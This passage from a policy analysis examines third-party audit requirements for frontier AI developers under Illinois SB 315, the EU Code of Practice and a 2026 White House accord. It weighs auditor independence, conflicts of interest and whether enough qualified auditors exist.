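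Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer follow a federal regime instead of the state's rules if Illinois officials designate that regime as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the federal regime must require independent outside audits, a condition that the California and New York laws do not impose. A federal law without an audit requirement would therefore not replace the Illinois audit unless Congress expressly overrode state law.

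### The EU code and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it has more legal weight than an ordinary pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code or by other means. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

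Under Appendix 3.5 of that chapter, developers supplement their own tests with evaluations by qualified independent outsiders. The code calls an evaluator independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches conclusions free from the developer's control. This definition is close to SB 813's, but it includes financial dependence, which California left out. Applied strictly, it would exclude Priya's firm. It has no explicit rule on an employee's shares, past jobs or relatives.

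The developer may go without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It may also do so if it has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

A separate part of the code helps evaluators whom the developer has not hired. Developers promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models for monitoring after release, and to publish how they choose them. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. Evaluators should normally be able to publish within 30 business days, much less than the 90 days that security researchers often allow.

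The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

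The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. A company in a hurry is likely to hire a firm it already uses, and such firms are the most likely to have other business with it. A company would not break any law by hiring an auditor with a conflict of interest. To make the commitment credible, each company could publish a statement, which would take an afternoon to write, giving its auditor's name, the fee, any other business between them and the lead auditor's financial interests.

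### Whether enough independent auditors exist

The main objection to compulsory audits is that nobody can do them yet. In May, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the state was demanding audits by "non-existent auditors" against "non-existent standards". It observed that no body certifies or licenses auditors of frontier AI safety, and that no generally accepted method exists for their work. Developers could still owe up to $3 million for not complying. NetChoice asked Illinois to drop the audit, or to commission a study and delay the requirement until the study's conditions were met.

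NetChoice testified that the bill left "unreasonable catastrophic risk" undefined and relied on a subjective idea of harm to children. Those complaints no longer apply because neither concept appears in the enacted law. NetChoice's point about standards remains strong, since an auditor who must follow generally accepted standards for frontier safety will not find an official set.

Latham & Watkins expects the rules on competence and financial independence to restrict the pool of eligible auditors significantly at first. Financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm suggests that developers consider companies that audit cybersecurity or algorithms, which could acquire the missing skills before 2028.

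Legislators have responded by allowing more time. Amendments to SB 315 moved its effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified auditors' qualifications, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The article lists Anthropic among those whose concerns the amendments addressed. New York's proposed audit would begin with verifiers the developer chooses and require accreditation only later. That order is sensible because the state could see how the early verifiers performed before deciding whom to accredit.

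Designation schemes are another response, since they show developers which organisations a public body considers competent. California must publish its criteria for IVOs by January 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five IVOs. But Illinois has no scheme of its own, and its audits begin on the date California's criteria are due, a year before California's register opens. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have to start without approval from either state.

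The number of people required is probably manageable. If ten developers meet the Illinois thresholds and each audit occupies six people for three months, the work would fill 15 full-time jobs. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures also takes fewer rare specialists than testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. The shortage will be worse if several states and the federal government demand separate audits, so they should accept one another's audits where the requirements match.

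Demand for audits can also create a supply of auditors. When the first audits under the Digital Services Act fell due in 2024, no established profession of platform auditors existed, yet the largest platforms found firms to do them, mostly big accounting firms. This weakens the claim that a legislature must wait for a profession to exist before requiring its services, although it does not show that the audits were good. The White House accord weakens the claim further, since Google and Meta, both long-standing members of NetChoice, have now agreed to hire outside auditors within weeks. However, they face no fines if they fail, and an audit of internal controls may be easier than the one Illinois requires.

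A shortage of auditors is a good reason to begin with modest rules on fees, since a 10 per cent limit would exclude most specialist firms. It is a much weaker reason to let lead auditors own shares in the developer. If a firm has three people senior enough to lead an audit, and each independently has a 15 per cent chance of owning the developer's shares, the chance that all three do is about 0.3 per cent. Illinois could therefore bar lead auditors from owning such shares and exclude almost no firms.
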